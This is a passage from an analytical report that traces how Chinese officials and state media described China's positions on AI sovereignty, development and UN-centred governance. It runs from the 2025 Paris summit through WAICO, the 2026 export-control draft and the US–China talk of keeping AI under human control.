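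His claim that participants praised China's "progress and principles of governance" is harder to check, because he named no participants. Xinhua's *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025) offers some support for the part about progress. It quotes Aiman Ezzat, the head of the French consulting company Capgemini, praising the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for their openness and energy efficiency. The article quotes no foreign official on China's principles of governance.

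Guo also left out most of what China had signed:

- the passages on human rights
- the tribute to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the other sentences on safety
- the commitment to start the UN dialogue and scientific panel under the Global Digital Compact

Guo chose to emphasise things other than human rights in a short answer that could not cover the whole document. The omission does not mean that Beijing was hiding the language, since English-speaking readers could read in both Xinhua's roundup and a report carried by China Daily that the signatories wanted "human rights-based" AI.

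Guo's omission of the UN commitment is more surprising. Five days earlier, Lin had named the Compact as China's aim, and the signatories had endorsed it. Guo could have accurately reported that China had got what it wanted, but he talked instead about a resolution for which China could claim credit. Mentioning the tribute to Seoul would have been awkward, since China had joined in commending a summit whose texts it had not signed.

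The Élysée's English version also has footnotes that the Canadian copy lacks, and they show how little the signature required. One limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes the military AI that the Initiative addresses. Another lists the nine founding members of the public interest AI platform, which do not include China.

### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign for different reasons. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance told the summit "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. CSIS added that Washington reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

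Vance also attacked China without naming it. He said "authoritarian regimes" were exporting subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and warned that accepting it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize the country's information infrastructure.

An AFP reporter asked Guo about these remarks and the American refusal. Guo did not mention Vance, the United States or the refusal in his reply. He said that China took the "safety and security of AI seriously", helped developing countries build capacity and wanted AI technologies to be open-source. He also said that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the concept of national security too far, and politicizing trade and technology.

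Guo's first objection, to drawing lines along ideological differences, comes almost word for word from the Initiative. There it is paired with the equal right to develop AI, which Guo left out. His reply was more pointed than anything in Xinhua's readout of Zhang's speech, but it was only an answer to a hostile question. Global Times made the objection its headline, *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), so for its readers it became China's answer to Vance.

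Guo did not make the sovereignty claim, although Vance had given him an obvious opening. Vance was warning governments about foreign suppliers that would interfere in their countries. The Initiative describes the same danger, but Vance presented China as the culprit. Guo could have replied that China asks every supplier to respect sovereignty and obey local law. Perhaps he did not want to prolong an argument about Chinese exports.

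| Text | Sovereignty claim | Development claim | UN-centred governance | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–China declaration, May 2024 | General respect for sovereignty; no duty on suppliers | Help for developing countries only | Cooperation to build on UN work | Bletchley Declaration welcomed |
| Lin, 7 February | Absent | Absent | Global Digital Compact named as an aim | Not yet signed |
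| Xinhua on Zhang's speech | Absent | Shared benefits only | Absent | Reported separately from the speech |
| Guo on the statement, 12 February | Absent | Absent | UN resolution cited; no claim about venue | Said to show a "positive attitude" |
| Guo on Vance, 12 February | Absent | Opposition to ideological lines; no equal right | Absent | Absent |

### How state media used the American absence

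State media made the comparison that Guo had avoided. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), a China Daily article, tied the Initiative's relevance to the American refusal to sign and attributed the idea to analysts. Neither of the two analysts it then cited made that argument. Yasir Habib Khan, who heads an institute in Pakistan, said China offered opportunities to developing countries, and Andy Mok, of a Beijing think tank, wrote about DeepSeek. The link appears to be the newspaper's own.

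Cao also wrote that leaders in Paris had hailed China's progress and its Initiative. The only leader Cao quoted after that was UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The quoted remarks did not mention China. Guo had claimed praise in much the same way two days earlier.

This coverage mostly left out Britain's refusal to sign. Cao, the Xinhua roundup and the report carried by China Daily all mentioned only the American refusal. The contrast between a cooperative China and an "America first" Washington is simpler without Britain, which refused because it found the text too vague. Gong (2025), in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, did report both refusals, but this was a signed comment in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily and so carries little weight as a guide to government policy.

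### Fu Ying's remarks

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, made the most direct Chinese comments on AI risk in Paris. She spoke at a Tony Blair Institute side event on 10 February, on a panel with Yoshua Bengio. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published her remarks as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They were not a statement of government policy, although she knows the official positions well.

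Asked how people in China saw the risks of AI, Fu said that the country had "signed the Bletchley Declaration" and also mentioned the Initiative's call for testing by risk level. She added that China paid close attention to the debate about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Fu was offering the signature as evidence that China took the dangers seriously. Neither Wu's reported words nor Ambassador Zheng's article had presented it that way in 2023, and Guo did not present the Paris signature that way either.

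Fu accused the United States of "consistent" efforts to block China's technological progress, which she said had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She called geopolitical interference a safety concern in its own right and said that if countries used advanced AI against one another, the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand. She also defended open-source models, saying that outsiders can find their flaws sooner. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse them, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to spot.

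Asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu pointed to a new government-backed network of institutions that she considered equivalent. CSIS judged that the network did not work quite like the American and British institutes. The network appears to be the China AI Development and Safety Association, which hosted an official side event the next day on the theme of "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

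## Whether the same claims lasted from mid-2025 to late 2026

Chinese officials kept making all three claims after Paris, often using wording from 2023. China's actions changed more than these claims did. In July 2026 it founded an AI organisation outside the United Nations, and in October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

The two signatures became less prominent in official accounts. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping listed China's contributions to AI governance. The list included the Global AI Governance Initiative, the UN resolution on capacity-building and the new organisation, but not the Bletchley Declaration or the Paris statement. A list of Chinese proposals would naturally leave out texts that many governments had negotiated, so the omission does not mean that Beijing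 regretted signing.

### The sovereignty claim

China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a 13-point programme, at the previous year's conference on 26 July 2025. The plan lists "respecting national sovereignty" among its principles and returns to it in a passage on the UN. Neither mention includes the core of the 2023 sovereignty claim, that companies selling AI abroad should obey local law. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) was just as general that day, promising that the organisation China was planning would "respect the principle of sovereignty".

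The rule for suppliers still appeared in reprinted documents. In a submission dated 17 November for a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, China (2025) included four existing documents, starting with the Initiative. Another was the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which calls for obeying the laws of countries "receiving the goods and services". None of the four mentions Bletchley or Paris. Two years on, the English version of the Initiative still lacked the phrase about foreign jurisdiction. The submission is good evidence that China had not withdrawn the claim, but poor evidence that its diplomats were actively promoting it, since somebody may simply have attached the standard set of files.

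By 2026 officials were more likely to connect sovereignty with culture. Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, told a UN meeting in Xi'an that AI should not reflect only one region's civilisation and must respect "the sovereignty of all countries". Xi had made the cultural argument in July without using the word "sovereignty".

A third version appears in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak institute. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 described a Chinese position paper from the week of Xi's speech that defends each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies. This protects the buyer's choice, including the choice to buy from China, whereas the 2023 clause restrained the seller. Another contributor, Veronika Blablová,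 said Chinese models were spreading abroad, and the change would suit a country in that position. But no official quoted here gave that reason, and conference speeches seldom set out legal duties.

### The New Delhi declaration

China also endorsed the declaration of the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations had signed it. Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, later gave a total of 91 signatories in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

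The text contains points that Beijing could have publicized. According to Vikaspedia, it stresses respect for national sovereignty, which neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text mentions. The preamble, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, is about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity.

The Chinese science ministry's account does not mention the declaration. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister, addressed the plenary on 19 February, and nine days later I-AIIG (2026), the AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, posted a report credited to the ministry. Chen presented Xi's Initiative, promised to help carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building and spoke of supporting the Global South. Bletchley Park was handled in much the same way: a vice minister from the same ministry promoted the Initiative, and Xinhua's readout left out the signing. The ministry may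 have drafted its text before the list of endorsements came out on 21 February, but either way, its account gives no reason for China's decision to sign. The institute did report that its own vice dean, Liang Zheng, had made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents.

The American signature removed the contrast that Chinese state media had drawn after Paris. It also shows how little these declarations require of their signatories. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quoted the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", but his government still signed the declaration.

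### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counted 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 37 members by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by SESEC, Europe's standards expert in China.

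Unlike the Bletchley and Paris declarations, this agreement is a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined its articles. Any state may apply to join. A Council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and its tasks include matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, aligning technical standards, and promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

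WAICO is an independent body "operating outside the UN system", according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). This is in some tension with the Initiative, in which China supported discussions *within* the UN on setting up an international institution for AI.

In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), a reporter from The Paper asked how WAICO related to the UN's own work on AI. Lin said China was committed to AI governance "under the UN framework", cited the capacity-building resolution and the Global Digital Compact, and promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. He did not say how the two bodies would divide the work or which would give way if they disagreed.

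Wang was clearer when he met the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, the same day. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), the ministry's readout, one of WAICO's three purposes is to support the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI". Ma had said a year earlier that it would "complement" the UN's efforts. Beijing thus presents the new body as helping the UN, not competing with it.

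Guterres gave that answer some support. He attended the signing, and in his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he thanked China for bringing the delegates together and spoke warmly of the 2023 Initiative. According to China's readout of a private meeting, he also promised that the UN would support WAICO in "playing an important role", but that readout is the only evidence here for the promise.

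Caster disputed Beijing's account, arguing that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism", which Xi repeated in Shanghai, to justify "parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership". In his view, WAICO can have influence without replacing any existing forum, by training officials, setting standards and getting members used to Chinese approaches, which they then promote elsewhere. Blablová was more doubtful that it would shape rules directly. She saw it mostly as a framework for projects China already ran with individual countries, but thought it could give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions".

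Magliveras called WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and pointed out that with only three ratifications, two members could form a quorum. But he also thought the UN had achieved little of substance on AI regulation and had no treaty in prospect, which left room for a newcomer. He asked how the UN's panel and dialogue could ignore binding rules if WAICO did produce them.

Both accounts could be true, as his question suggests. WAICO could feed the UN process, as Wang said, and in doing so give China more influence over what the UN discusses, as Blablová expected. The founding agreement does not settle the matter, because the convergence clause supports Beijing's reading but the articles Magliveras described leave decisions to WAICO's own Council.

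Officials described the UN's role in much the same way throughout this period. In April 2026, China's envoy in Vienna promised firm support for the UN as the "main channel" (China Daily, 2026). In its statement as chair of the Shanghai conference, China backed the UN dialogue and scientific panel, called for attention to the fragmentation of AI governance, and announced WAICO (*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, Jiemian, 2026).

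| Speaker or text | Date | Words for the UN's role |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | July 2025 | "main channel" |
| Ma | July 2025 | "main channel" |
| Envoy in Vienna, in China Daily | April 2026 | "main channel" |
| Xi | 17 July 2026 | "important role" |
| Wang, in the ministry's readout | 17 July 2026 | "primary role" |
| Chair's Statement | July 2026 | "central role" |
| Sun | August 2026 | "main channel" |

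Xi, the most senior speaker, used the weakest phrase, but this is weak evidence of a change in position, since Sun went back to "main channel" six weeks later while praising Xi's speech at length. Wang's "primary role" may not be a variation, because the Chinese phrase for "main channel" in the Shanghai Declaration, 主渠道作用, could be translated either way.

China's conduct did change. In Paris, it had endorsed two UN bodies as the next step in AI governance. It still supported both in 2026, but it had also built its own institution, WAICO, in Shanghai. That makes its claim to favour UN-centred governance less convincing without contradicting it, and the claim will become weaker if China takes new rules to WAICO before the UN.

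### The development claim and China's export controls

Officials repeated the development claim throughout the summer of 2026. On the day of the WAICO signing, a CCTV reporter asked Lin about an article in The Economist that called Chinese open-source AI a trap. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), he replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade". Guo Jiakun had said the first half of this after Paris.

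The Chair's Statement restored the equal right that Guo had left out, calling for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". Lin said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026) that China had written the statement as host after wide consultation. The statement is therefore better evidence of China's position than of the positions of the hundred or so countries and organisations at the conference. Sun added in August that a few countries and companies must not "monopolize AI resources". Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

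On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on AI exports. The 23 listed technologies include some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Although the rules were only a draft, exporters of the listed technologies had to register in advance until a final list took effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

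The exemption matters because officials since Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley Park had promoted open-source AI as China's contribution to other countries' development. Under the draft, nobody would lose access to what Chinese laboratories had already published. Future open-source exports are less secure, since they would get simplified licensing rather than a full exemption. The draft also limits countries' equal right to develop AI more than their equal right to use it. They would remain largely free to use Chinese AI, but may need Beijing's permission if developing their own requires an unpublished Chinese technique.

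Beijing could defend the draft by citing its own texts. The Action Plan called for removing "technology barriers" but promised open flow only for "non-sensitive technology resources", so more than a year earlier China had reserved the right to hold back sensitive technology. The Chinese version of the Initiative condemns only "malicious" obstruction, and a government that restricts exports to prevent misuse can say it is not acting maliciously.

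But Washington can defend its chip controls in the same way. Three months before the draft, Xi had called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". China can still argue that its list is narrower or its motives better, but it would then be arguing about which restrictions are justified. Its conduct no longer fits the simpler claim of earlier years that China shares technology while the United States blocks it.

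### Human control

The safety language lasted best, and by 2026 it had become more specific. Wu had told the Bletchley summit that AI must always remain under human control, a line from the Initiative. The Action Plan used the vaguer "safety and controllability" in 2025, but a year later the Chair's Statement repeated Wu's wording almost exactly. Xi said AI should be "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

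The Chair's Statement also contains warnings that are not in Wu's quoted remarks or the readout of Zhang Guoqing's Paris speech. It names frontier models as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading AI companies to proceed "with prudence". Sun referred to reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. These warnings are closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything Chinese officials were quoted as saying when China signed it, though neither Sun nor the Chair's Statement cites the Declaration. The warnings are more likely a response to more capable models than a delayed effect of the signature, and Sun pointed to that year's alarm about AI safety.

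In November 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. The Chinese phrase was three years old, and it was no more precise about who must control which systems, or how anyone would check. But China had first offered the principle to the whole world, and was now applying it to a direct understanding with Washington.

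The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had made a narrower agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and the Chinese wording is too general to confirm it.
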